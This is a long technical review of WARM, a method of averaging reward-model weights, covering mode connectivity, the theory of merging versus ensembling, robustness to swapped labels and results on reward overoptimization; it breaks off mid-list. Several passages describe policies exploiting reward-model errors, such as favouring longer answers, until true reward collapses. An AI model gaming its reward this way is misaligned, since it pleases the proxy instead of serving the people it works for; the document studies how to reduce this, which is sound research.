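In one experiment, some image classifiers were trained on photographs with a small added box whose position revealed the correct category. These classifiers learned to rely on the box, while those trained without it learned to use the picture. The loss rose along the straight line between the weights of the two kinds of model, even after their neurons were reordered, although a curved path with low loss connected them.

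They then took models that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on pictures without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned model stayed connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the model stopped relying on the box.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 models after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean pictures. 60% of the original training pictures had the box. The last column measures how often a model predicts the category that the box indicates when the picture shows something unrelated, so lower is better.

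| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in a random position | Informative box, unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 70.6% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The paper's own method deliberately creates a barrier between the fine-tuned model and the original, and pushes the model to form the same internal features with and without the box. Both parts were necessary. The "output layer first" row is the procedure WARM uses to initialize its reward models. In this experiment, it did little to remove a shortcut the network had already learned.

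### The price of staying connected

These results explain the precautions in the WARM recipe. Shared pretraining gives the reward models a common basin, and moderate learning rates make them less likely to leave it. Juneja and colleagues provide some support for the shared, probed scoring head. They found that training the output layer first greatly reduced the barriers between BERT models and largely removed the separate groups. Their comparison does not show whether the probing or the sharing was responsible, because the original models had different random output layers, whereas separate probing runs arrive at almost the same one. Sharing an output layer also does not always keep models together, since the 48 grammar models appear to have started with the same one and one model still ended up separated from the rest.

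Each precaution also makes the reward models more alike. Juneja and colleagues note that models with a probed output layer are more uniform, so combining them helps less. Neyshabur and colleagues saw the same effect from pretraining, where two fine-tuned networks made more similar mistakes than two trained from scratch. The deliberate differences between WARM's training runs restore some variety, but they must be small enough to keep the models in one basin.

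If the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues is right, models that rely on the same features can always be connected, at least after rearranging their weights, while models that rely on different features often cannot. Reward models that share the same shortcuts may therefore be the easiest to merge. Suppose nine of ten reward models have learned to favour long answers and the tenth has learned to judge the content. The nine will probably merge without trouble, but a barrier may separate them from the tenth. A developer who drops any model that lowers the accuracy of the average would then discard the only model without the bias.

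In the grammar task, too, the one BERT model that was cut off from the other 47 did better on unfamiliar kinds of sentences, scoring 0.576 against the others' average of 0.537, where 1 is perfect. But isolated models are not always better. On MNLI the small group relied more heavily on word overlap, and leaving it out of an average would have been right. Even the members of the large group, though well connected, largely shared this weakness. They were wrong about 70% of the time on sentences designed to defeat that shortcut, where a coin toss would be wrong half the time.

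Lubana and colleagues explicitly do not claim that connected models must rely on the same features. Models that use different features may still be joined by a low-loss path if those features are about equally complex, so a set of reward models that merges well could contain useful variety. Their evidence is also limited to image classifiers with an artificial cue, and a reward model's bias towards length or confident wording is harder to isolate than a box in a picture. A low barrier shows that the average will work about as well as its members on the test data, but not that the members have different faults.

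## Is averaging weights the same as averaging scores?

A merged reward model and a prediction ensemble of the same members give nearly the same scores if the members' weights are close enough. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* with a short calculus argument, which explains why averaging weights can bring much of the benefit of an ensemble. The two methods still differ slightly, and Ramé and colleagues attribute WARM's resistance to wrong labels to that difference.

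### Why the scores nearly agree

Take one prompt and one answer, and treat the score r(φ) as a function of the weights alone. Write φ̄ for the mean weights, which are the weights of the merged model, and δᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ for the offset of member i from that mean. A Taylor expansion around φ̄ approximates each member's score:

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + gᵀδᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ.

Here g lists how steeply the score rises with each weight, and the matrix H holds the second derivatives, which measure how those slopes change as the weights move. Offsets from a mean always add up to zero. Averaging over the M members therefore cancels the linear terms and leaves

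mean score − merged score ≈ ½ · (average of δᵢᵀHδᵢ over the members).

The effect appears in a two-layer network with one weight per layer. Its score is b · v, where b is the first layer's weight and v is the second's.

| Member 1 (b, v) | Member 2 (b, v) | Members' scores | Mean score | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.44 and 0.64 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1.1, 1.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.21 and 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
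| 1.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.96 and 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The offsets in the second row are half those in the first. The difference between the two members' scores also halves, from 0.80 to 0.40, but the gap between the mean score and the merged score falls to a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.01. In the third row the gap has the opposite sign, and the merged model gives a higher score than either member.

For a reward model, much of this gap may not matter, because a gap of the same size on both answers cancels out.

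### When the gap is small

The gap between averaging weights and averaging scores is small if the members' weights are close to their mean, or if the score is close to linear in the weights along the directions in which the members differ. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks with the square of the largest distance between a member and the mean. The distance term in their error formula comes from this result.

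The proof sets no threshold for how close the models must be. The WARM paper justifies the approximation for models whose distance is much smaller than 1, but a raw distance is hard to interpret without knowing the curvature. The image networks that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned ended up about 200 apart and still averaged well. Developers have to measure whether the approximation holds for a given set of reward models.

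Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned networks are close to linear in their weights. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) shows that if a network's slopes with respect to its weights stop changing before two runs separate, the merged model and the ensemble agree up to third-order terms. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks. They found that, at each layer, the features of the averaged network were often close to the average of the two networks' features. They conjecture that fine-tuned networks are approximately linear maps from weights to features, which would make merging and ensembling nearly interchangeable.

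Izmailov and colleagues compared averaging weights with averaging predictions for an image classifier, using several checkpoints from one training run. The class probabilities predicted by the merged network and the ensemble differed by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.126 for consecutive checkpoints. The merged network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.3% of the images, while consecutive checkpoints agreed on at most 87.3%. Averaging weights is therefore a useful approximation to averaging predictions, but the remaining gap is more than 60% of the difference between consecutive checkpoints.

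Weight averaging fails for networks that share no earlier training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to random on standard benchmarks. When the models instead continued training from a common pretrained model, averaging their weights worked slightly better than ensembling them.

Ramé and colleagues compared the two methods for reward models on the out-of-distribution pairs. They interpolated between two models' weights and combined the models' scores in the same proportions. The accuracies stayed close, whether the models differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint.

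### Which of the two has the lower loss

Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss between a merged classifier and an ensemble. The Bradley-Terry loss is a classification loss with two options, so the formula carries over. For an equal average of two reward models it becomes

merged loss − ensemble loss ≈ ⅛ · [q(1 − q)D² − C], averaged over the preference pairs.

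Here q is the probability the merged model assigns to the labeller's choice, and D is how far the two members disagree about the difference between the answers' scores. C is the second derivative of the merged model's loss along the line between the members. C favours merging when it is positive, which happens when the loss curves upwards, as it does near the bottom of a basin.

The term with D always favours the ensemble. It is largest when the members disagree and the merged model is undecided. If D is 1 and q is ½, it adds about 0.03 to the merged model's loss.

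This approximation predicted the actual differences well for fine-tuned CLIP models, except at a learning rate of 1e-4, which is also the highest rate WARM uses. The networks and training setups differ too much for the learning rates to be directly comparable, but the result is a reason not to assume that WARM's members are always close enough.

In practice the difference between the methods has a direction. Wortsman and colleagues' results for CLIP show higher accuracy for ensembles on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas merging did about as well or better on five sets of unfamiliar pictures:

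| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

With the larger ViT-G network, the greedy soup and greedy ensemble were practically tied on ImageNet, but the soup scored 85.02% on the shifted sets and the ensemble 84.33%. Ensembling also made the models' stated confidence more accurate, while merging did not. The Taylor argument limits the size of such differences but doesn't explain why merging would do better on unfamiliar inputs in particular.

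### Features that only some members learn

Lin, Tan and colleagues proposed a reason in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023). They distinguish invariant features, which indicate the right answer everywhere, from spurious features, which do so only in the training data. For example, an animal's shape is invariant, but its background is spurious if the training pictures always show cows on grass and camels on sand.

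Suppose one model relies on shape and background and another on shape and fur. Shown a brown dog on grass, the first assigns 0.4 to dog and 0.6 to cow because of the grass. The second assigns 0.4 to dog and 0.6 to camel because of the brown fur. Both are wrong, but their average correctly picks dog, with 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for each of the others. Different spurious features rarely lead to the same wrong answer, so combining models weakens each feature's influence. Lin and colleagues found many real pictures that the original CLIP and a fine-tuned version both got wrong but an average of the two got right.

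An ensemble has this benefit too. To distinguish the two methods, Lin and colleagues used a simplified two-layer network, in which a selector picks out features and a head turns them into scores. Suppose only one of two members uses a certain feature, so its selector and head both have weight 1 for that feature, while the other member's both have weight 0. The ensemble averages the members' outputs and gives the feature weight ½. The merged network averages each layer separately, so the feature passes through two weights of ½ and ends up with weight ¼. A feature that both members use keeps weight 1 with both methods.

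Merging therefore favours shared features, which helps if the shared features are mostly reliable. Lin and colleagues simulated their simplified network under a strong distribution shift:

| Features each member uses | Features the members share | Merged | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 invariant, 3 spurious | none | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 2 invariant, 3 spurious | 1 invariant, 1 spurious | 94.3% | 94.0% |
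| 5 invariant, 20 spurious | 4 invariant, 1 spurious | 99.9% | 98.9% |

These simulations check only the algebra and don't test how trained networks behave. Lin and colleagues conjecture that real networks share more of their invariant features than of their spurious ones, because few features are invariant and most models find some of them.

The test of the theory on real networks was indirect. Merging the original CLIP with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet beat the ensemble of the two on variants of ImageNet, where both models should have learned the relevant features. It did no better than the ensemble on pictures of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which a model learns little from ImageNet. These results agree with the theory, but nobody measured which features the models shared.

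### From p to p squared

Ramé and colleagues adapted this model to explain WARM. Instead of two particular members, they considered many training runs, each of which learns feature j with probability pⱼ. They assume that:

- each feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others;
- every input is a collection of these features, each pointing towards the correct label, plus a little noise;
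- a run either uses a feature fully or ignores it.

The head then gives weight to exactly the features the selector picks. Lin and colleagues proved that such a head is optimal with unlimited training data and little noise.

Let fᵢⱼ be 1 if run i uses feature j, and 0 if it does not. In a single run the feature passes through the selector and the head, so its weight is fᵢⱼ · fᵢⱼ, which equals fᵢⱼ because 0 and 1 are their own squares. As M grows, with independent runs, the two methods give

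ensemble weight = average of fᵢⱼ → pⱼ

merged weight = (average of fᵢⱼ) · (average of fᵢⱼ) → pⱼ².

If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another, the ensemble gives the two features weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. The merged model gives them weights of 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1. If the common feature reflects the quality of an answer and the rare one helps a run fit a few wrong labels, merging nearly removes the rare one.

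With a limited number of runs the effect is weaker. The share of runs that use a feature varies by chance, with variance p(1 − p)/M, and this adds to the average of its square:

expected merged weight = p² + p(1 − p)/M.

| M | Weight for p = 0.9 | Weight for p = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.055 | about 16 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.019 | about 43 to 1 |
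| No limit | 0.810 | 0.010 | 81 to 1 |

An ensemble's expected ratio is 9 to 1 for every M. Getting most of the theoretical advantage of merging therefore requires more members than the six or ten that Ramé and colleagues averaged.

The ensemble's weight minus the merged weight is p − p² = p(1 − p), which is exactly the second-order term of the Taylor expansion for this simplified network. The gap is 0.09 for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, but that is a tenth of the common feature's weight in the ensemble and nine tenths of the rare feature's.

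### How much of this applies to real reward models

The derivation is sound under its assumptions, but the 81 to 1 ratio is almost certainly far too high for fine-tuned networks. In the simplified model, each weight is either fully on or off, so runs differ as much as possible. WARM's runs differ less because they start from a shared pretrained network and stay close to it.

Lin and colleagues analyzed that case for a two-layer network. The network's output is the sum of the pretrained network's output, a part that depends on the changes in one layer at a time, and a part that multiplies the changes in both layers. Merging and ensembling differ only in the last part. If that part supplied a tenth of the weight that fine-tuning adds to each feature, the ratio would be 9.8 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. Moderate learning rates and the other measures that make averaging safe also shrink this part,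 which is supposed to make merging better than an ensemble.

The shared scoring head has a similar effect. If it stayed the same in every run, only the selectors would differ, and the merged weight in the two-layer model would be p, as in the ensemble. But WARM fine-tunes the head too, and a deep network has many other layers whose changes can multiply together. Nobody has measured how large the squared part is in a real reward model.

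Independence is doubtful too, because WARM's runs see the same preference pairs with the same wrong labels, only in a different order. If a mistake is hard to fit, each run may memorize it through different features, and merging should weaken them. But if labellers repeat a mistake, such as preferring longer answers, every run can learn it as a general rule, and p is then high even though the rule is wrong. Ramé and colleagues found that merged models fitted deliberately reversed labels less than ensembles did, but the reversals followed no such pattern.

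The formula depends only on how often runs learn a feature, not on whether the feature is correct. Compared with an ensemble, merging would therefore give more relative weight to a length bias that nine out of ten reward models share. A feature that every run learns (p = 1) keeps its full weight under both methods, but merging strengthens it relative to features that only some runs learn. Lin and colleagues saw the effect of shared features in ensembles of digit classifiers. When the training pictures contained 32 misleading colour patches, 16 networks together reached 64.9% accuracy under a strong shift, compared with 49.3% for one. With a single misleading colour, which every network learned, one network scored 27.9% and 16 together scored 27.8%.

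The most direct support comes from *Fuse to Forget* (2023), which trained pairs of models so that both learned one artificial shortcut and each also learned one of its own. Averaging their weights largely removed the separate shortcuts, while the shared shortcut survived with a small drop in accuracy. The averaged model also kept its general ability at the task. Training one model on the combined data removed less of the separate shortcuts. But the models in each pair learned from different datasets, which guaranteed that they would differ. WARM's members all train on the same data, so their shortcuts probably overlap more.

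The simplified model also treats all runs as equally confident. Lin and colleagues showed that a member with much larger outputs can dominate the average and cancel some of the benefit. Reward models trained with different learning rates could differ in this way, since training on comparisons does not directly fix the scale of the scores. An ensemble can rescale each member's scores before averaging them. Rescaling models before merging their weights is harder because the imbalance may lie in any layer. When Lin and colleagues rescaled only the last layer of the fine-tuned CLIP model before averaging, accuracy hardly changed.

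### Deeper networks and smoother rewards

Ramé and colleagues suggest that in a network with L layers the weight would be p^L instead of p², because a feature would have to pass through every layer and each averaged layer would multiply its weight by p. This follows from the same calculation if the network is a simple chain in which each run either passes a feature through all the layers or blocks it in all of them.

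Language models are built differently. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running signal, so a feature can bypass most layers. If the formula held literally, a feature that 90% of runs learn would keep only 8% of its weight in a 24-layer model, and the merged model would rank answers almost entirely by features that every run learns. That is unlikely because merged models and ensembles have similar accuracies. The exponent L is best read as a conjecture that merging favors shared features more strongly in deeper models.

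Their other proposal is that merged rewards are smoother, meaning that a small change to an answer changes its score less. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K · (distance between x and x′)

holds for all pairs of inputs. Sharp jumps in the reward make reinforcement learning unstable, because a policy can gain or lose many points through a trivial rewording. If such jumps come from features that only a few runs learn, merging should reduce them.

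This is true in the simplified model. Suppose there is one feature with p = 0.9 and a hundred equally strong ones with p = 0.1. The steepest slope of the ensemble's score is about 1.5 times its weight on the common feature, while the merged score's steepest slope is about 1.01 times its own weight on that feature. We compare each slope with the common feature's weight because merging also shrinks all the scores. Shrinking alone would flatten the reward without making it more reliable, just as a larger KL coefficient β would.

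Ramé and colleagues argue for smoothness in real reward models but don't prove or measure it. A direct test would make small edits that don't change an answer's quality, put the scores from merged models, ensembles and single models on the same scale, and compare how much they change.

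## What do the gains against wrong labels and unfamiliar text amount to?

Merged reward models repeat fewer of the wrong labels in their training data than ensembles do, but are only slightly more accurate on unfamiliar text, usually by about a percentage point or less. In the WARM paper, Ramé and colleagues measured both effects as pairwise accuracy.

### Swapping a quarter of the labels

The test with 25% of the training labels swapped used two models that had the same settings but had seen the data in different orders. It compared averaging the models' weights with averaging their scores, each in varying proportions, and repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of models.

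The accuracies below are approximate because the results appear only as plots. Each range covers everything on the curves, including the two member models, the merged models and the ensembles. For swapped labels, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better.

| Data | First two models | Eight other pairs of models | Merged model compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, swapped labels | 45–49% | 32–58% | Clearly lower |
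| Training, correct labels | 89.4–90.2% | 83–91% | Slightly lower |
| Validation | 76.6–77.8% | 74–79% | Similar or slightly higher |
| Out-of-distribution | 70.8–71.6% | 69–73% | Higher |

Merged models agreed with the swapped labels up to about 6 points less often than ensembles did. Their advantage on the other data was never more than about 2 points.

The drop in memorization is the clearer finding, but most of the memorization remained. A model that had learned nothing from the swapped labels would probably judge those pairs as accurately as it judges the validation pairs, so it would be right about 77% of the time and agree with the wrong label about 23% of the time. The first two models and their combinations agreed with the wrong label 45% to 49% of the time, so merging removed at most 4 points of an excess of about 26. By this estimate, a merged model memorizes nearly as many wrong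 labels as an ensemble, which, Ramé and colleagues write, "simply memorizes the corrupted samples".

Judging by the eight other pairs, the members' training seems to matter more than how they are combined. The pair that memorized least agreed with only 32% to 34% of the swapped labels. If the plots show the pairs in the same order throughout, that pair's out-of-distribution accuracy was 71.8% to 72.6%, higher than the first two models reached alone or combined. The pair that memorized most agreed with 45% to 58% of the swapped labels and scored 69% to 71.5% out of distribution. Differences in learning rate are a likely cause, although the paper does not list each pair's settings.

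Shorter training might also have reduced memorization. Each training run covered 1.28 million pairs. If the training set has one pair per post, each model saw every label about eleven times, and such repetition helps a network memorize individual wrong labels. The experiment did not include an unmerged model trained for fewer steps, so it cannot show whether merging would still outperform one.

### The same comparison with clean labels

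With clean training labels, Ramé and colleagues compared merging and ensembling on the out-of-distribution data for four pairs of models:

- two checkpoints from one run, after 8,000 and 10,000 steps;
- two runs with the same settings but a different data order;
- two runs with different learning rates, 1e-4 and 4e-5;
- two runs that started from different instruction-tuning checkpoints, at steps 8,000 and 12,000 (Baklava).

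All the curves lie between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Combining two models therefore gained at most 0.7 points, or seven more correct rankings per thousand. Merged models did slightly better than ensembles.

A gain of 0.7 points is too large to be explained by which pairs happened to be in the test set. If two models disagree on 10% of 92,000 independent pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.1 points. But the evidence for each kind of variety comes from only one pair of models, so we can't tell from the plots which kind works best.

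Merging recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Swapping a quarter of the labels lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from about 76% to about 71%. For the first two models trained on swapped labels, the best combination was at most 0.8 points more accurate than the worse model, about a sixth of that loss.

Using a larger network made more difference. The control reward model scored 80.1% on the same data, about four points higher than the small models trained on clean labels.

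### Adding more models

Averaging more than two models helped a little more. Ramé and colleagues added their ten clean-label models to the average in five different orders. Accuracy stayed between about 75.2% and 76.8%, including for the single models that start each curve. The five curves must meet at M = 10 because they all average the same ten models there.

The error formula for weight averaging predicts these diminishing returns. Leaving out the distance term, averaging M models instead of using one reduces the expected error by

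(1 − 1/M) · (variance − covariance).

Two models give half of the largest possible reduction, six give 83% and ten give 90%. If accuracy improved in proportion, a gain of 0.7 points from two models would become about 1.2 points with six and 1.4 points with an unlimited number. The last four models in the WARM ranking were also less accurate than the first six, so adding them is even less useful.

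### Why averaging should help on unfamiliar inputs

The theoretical reason to expect any gain on unfamiliar text comes from DiWA (Diverse Weight Averaging), the 2022 image-recognition method behind the error formula. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues distinguished two kinds of distribution shift. In a diversity shift, the inputs change, for example from photographs to sketches. In a correlation shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, for example when a colour paired with one digit in training is paired with another in the test.

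A diversity shift mainly increases the variance. For a very wide network, and under strong simplifying assumptions, they derived

variance on new inputs = (n / 2λ) · MMD² + terms that do not depend on the shift.

Here n is the number of training examples, and λ measures the size of a training input, assumed to be the same for all of them. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the test inputs are from the training inputs. Training data constrains a network's predictions less on inputs that are unlike it, so separate runs disagree more on those inputs. Averaging cancels part of that disagreement.

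A correlation shift increases the bias instead. The increase is the average squared difference between the old and new correct answers, and averaging more models does not reduce it. The researchers confirmed that weight averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed at test time.

Reward models face both kinds of shift. A policy that starts writing in an unfamiliar style causes a diversity shift, where averaging should help. A policy that lengthens its summaries without improving them causes a correlation shift, where averaging does not help if all the averaged models rely on length.

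Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues tested DiWA on DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks in which a model is trained on some types of image and tested on another. The table compares 20 runs that started from the same probed output layer. The single run shown is the one with the highest validation accuracy.

| Benchmark | Single run | Ensemble of 20 | Weight average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
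| VLCS | 78.1% | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| OfficeHome | 69.4% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 50.4% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| DomainNet | 44.3% | 47.0% | 47.4% |
| Mean | 65.6% | 67.2% | 67.6% |

Weight averaging gained 2.0 points over the single run but only 0.4 over the ensemble. When the output layer started from random values, the ensemble scored higher, 67.1% against 66.8%, partly because some bad runs lowered the weight-averaged model's scores on two of the benchmarks.

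Given these results, a modest gain on unfamiliar text is plausible. The results are not evidence about wrong labels, because the DiWA analysis assumes the labels contain no errors.

### What merging forgets

*Fuse to Forget*, the 2023 study of averaging models with different shortcuts, also tested memorization directly. It used three copies of GPT-2, a small language model, each fine-tuned for ten passes on 3,000 news articles. All three copies saw the same 1,000 articles, and the other 2,000 were selected at random separately for each copy.

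The memorization score compares how likely an article is under the original GPT-2 and under the fine-tuned model. It is 1 for the original model and falls as a model memorizes more. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new articles, so lower is better.

| Model | Memorization of articles that one copy saw | Memorization of articles that all copies saw | Perplexity on new articles |
|---|---|---|---|
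| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| One fine-tuned copy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35–36 |
| Average of the three copies | about 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| One model trained on all the articles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.5 |

Averaging removed much of what only one copy had memorized, but almost none of what all three had memorized. All of WARM's members were trained on every swapped label, which may explain why merging left most of the memorization in place.

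Giving each reward model a different portion of the labels might therefore protect better against wrong labels, since each one would affect only one of the models being averaged. But each model would also learn from less data. In the GPT-2 experiment, the single model trained on all the articles predicted new ones better than the averaged model did. Ramé and colleagues suggest merging reward models trained on data from different groups of labellers, but they did not try it.

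Merging also cannot separate wrong labels from correct but unusual ones. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, merged image classifiers trained on eight different tasks and checked which training examples the merged model no longer classified correctly. The hardest 30% of examples made up more than half of these. Some hard examples are mislabelled, but many are just rare, and removing the hardest 1% to 10% from training made the merged model worse. The same may be happening in WARM, where merged models were also slightly less accurate than ensembles on correctly labelled training pairs.

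Horoi and colleagues found that memorization of hard examples more than doubled between 256 and 2,048 training steps. Stopping earlier improved most of the merging methods they tried, sometimes by several points, but it did not improve plain averaging, the method WARM uses, when they fine-tuned all the weights. They also merged models trained on different tasks, and such models conflict more than reward models trained on the same pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about WARM.

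### Random swaps and human mistakes

Random swaps are a mild kind of error because they leave the majority preference unchanged. Suppose labellers prefer answer A with probability P, and a random quarter of the labels are then swapped. A now wins with probability

0.75P + 0.25(1 − P) = 0.25 + 0.5P.

If P was 90%, it becomes 70%. The score difference that fits these labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still has the higher score. With enough data, a reward model could therefore learn the right ranking despite the swaps. The swaps do harm when there are too few labels to average out the noise, because each run can then fit different mistakes. These differences between runs are variance, the part of the error that averaging can reduce.

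Experiments with single reward models show the same pattern. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, although the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with 25% random label noise scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test. The paper describes this score as competitive with noise-free training. The five-point loss in the WARM experiment is large by comparison, and the many passes over the data may have contributed to it.

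Human mistakes are less random. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between two AI answers and justify their choice, but sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. In a similar test, language models used as judges were more likely to accept a false account of their choice if their preference had been weak. If people behave similarly, errors will be concentrated in close comparisons.

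Wrong labels do more damage in pairs with close scores than in pairs with a clear difference. Wu trained reward models with 30% of the labels swapped, either in the pairs with the largest score differences or in those with the smallest. For the smaller of two networks, swapping the clear pairs reversed 23% of the model's preferences, and swapping the close pairs reversed 40%. Swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, reversed 44%.

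Wu also found that the models relied more on length as random label noise increased. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of the labels swapped. Every model in a merge is likely to learn such a shortcut, although Wu did not test merging.

The WARM accuracy tests would also miss many systematic errors, because PaLM-L supplied the labels and a reward model that copied its biases would score higher.

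Merging can reduce systematic errors when the members have different ones. *Fuse to Forget* trained one tweet classifier on data that linked the label to the author's age and another on data that linked it to gender. It measured bias as the difference in predictions between the two age groups or between men and women. Averaging the classifiers reduced bias from 0.185 to 0.063 for age and from 0.122 to 0.047 for gender, and lowered accuracy by less than one point. A model trained on the combined data was less biased on gender (0.033), more biased on age (0.099) and more accurate than the averaged model.

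The closest test with real human errors is in image recognition, and it used weights averaged along a single training run. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) used pictures, about 40% of which people had mislabelled. The averaged model reached 65.15% accuracy partway through training, then fell to 55.5% as the learning rate decreased and the network memorized the wrong labels. Averaging helped while it kept the network from fitting the errors, but it did not undo the later memorization.

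Recent work on noisy preferences has mostly tested methods other than merging. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) trained reward models with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped, but compared its method with standard training and two noise-corrected losses, not with merging. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) included WARM and used human-labelled preferences, but it compared the finished policies, which does not show whether merging made the reward models memorize fewer wrong labels.

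## How much overoptimization did merging remove in the original experiments?

Policies trained against merged reward models reached a higher control reward than policies trained against single models and kept it for longer, but the control reward still collapsed eventually. Ramé and colleagues tested merging in best-of-N, where the reward model is only used to choose among finished summaries, and in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Merging made much more difference in reinforcement learning.

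The paper shows most of these results as curves, so the values for control reward below are approximate.

### Best-of-N

A PaLM policy wrote up to 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and a T5 policy wrote up to 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. Ramé and colleagues used five reward models to select from these summaries: the two best single models, an ensemble of those two, a model made by merging them (M = 2), and a model made by merging the best six (M = 6).

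The gain in the table is the average control reward of the summaries that the M = 6 model chose, minus that of the best single model's choices, at the N where the difference was largest. The last column converts the gain into a win rate with the Bradley-Terry formula, so a gain of 0.35 becomes σ(0.35), or 59%. The win rate is only a rough guide because it treats the average gain as if it applied to every post.

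| Summaries by | Training labels | Control reward, all methods | Largest gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, N up to 8 | Clean | 4.0 to 5.8 | 0.14 | 53% |
| PaLM, N up to 8 | 25% swapped | 3 to 5 | 0.25 | 56% |
| T5, N up to 1,000 | Clean | 3 to 7 | 0.35 | 59% |
| T5, N up to 1,000 | 25% swapped | 3.0 to 6.5 | 0.6 | 65% |

The M = 2 model also did better than the ensemble and both single models in all four settings, though by less than the M = 6 model did. The gains were larger with swapped labels, as expected if merging reduces the harm from wrong labels. Most of the rise in control reward came from having more summaries to choose from, and with clean labels, merging contributed less than a tenth of it.

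The clean T5 result also slightly overstates the benefit of merging. This was the test in which the second-ranked single model chose better summaries than the first, so merging gained less than 0.35 over the better of the two.

PaLM-L, the language model that had labelled the training data, compared the chosen T5 summaries in pairs. Merged models' choices won up to 92.5% of comparisons with a randomly picked summary, but this mainly reflects best-of-N itself, since every reward model beat random picking by a wide margin. In direct comparisons with the other reward models' choices, the M = 6 model's choices won between about 50% and 62% of the time with clean labels, and between about 50% and 70% with swapped labels.

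A win rate of 92.5% also leaves plenty of room for improvement. If a reward model ranked summaries exactly as the judge does, its choice from N summaries would beat a fresh random summary with probability N/(N + 1), which is 92.3% for N = 12 and 99.9% for N = 1,000. Even at its best, a merged model choosing from up to 1,000 summaries did only about as well as such a model would when choosing from 12.

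These tests show that merged models choose better summaries, but they provide little evidence about overoptimization because hardly any occurred. Ramé and colleagues note that T5 summaries kept improving as N increased to 1,000. Best-of-1,000 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 5.9, while their reinforcement-learning runs reached several hundred. KL values from the two methods are not directly comparable, but the control reward was also lower in the best-of-N tests, where it stayed below about 7, than with reinforcement learning, where it reached about 11.

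### The test with labels from the control model

Ramé and colleagues also ran a version of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-model test, in which the control model supplied both the training labels and the final scores.

The merged models again did better than the ensemble and the single models on T5 summaries, but the largest gain was about 0.125, roughly a third of the gain in the main clean-label test. Ramé and colleagues observed that training on the control model's labels changed how much the reward models differed, so they considered this setup less realistic and preferred labels from PaLM-L. If the models did become more alike, the theory of weight averaging predicts a smaller gain.

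Ramé and colleagues used only best-of-N for this check. Training policies by reinforcement learning in the same setup would have been the closest match to the experiments that established the overoptimization curve.

A separate best-of-N test used two reward models trained with Baklava, which starts them from different instruction-tuning checkpoints. The gains over the best single model were at most about 0.06 on PaLM summaries and 0.15 on T5 summaries.

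### Reinforcement learning with clean labels

For the main test, Ramé and colleagues trained PaLM-XS policies with a version of REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO. A second network predicts the reward for each summary, and the algorithm makes a summary more likely if its actual reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. Each step used 128 summaries, and the KL coefficient β was 0.003. According to their slides on the method, the reward models had 1 billion parameters, the policy had 8 billion and the labeller had 340 billion.

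The control reward rose at first and then fell, as in earlier work on overoptimization. The reward models differed in how high it rose and when it fell:

- **Single models.** The control reward peaked lowest and collapsed early.
- **Ensemble of two.** The collapse still came early, and the control reward was clearly lower than with the merged model of the same two members.
- **Merged, M = 2.** The peak was higher than with the ensemble.
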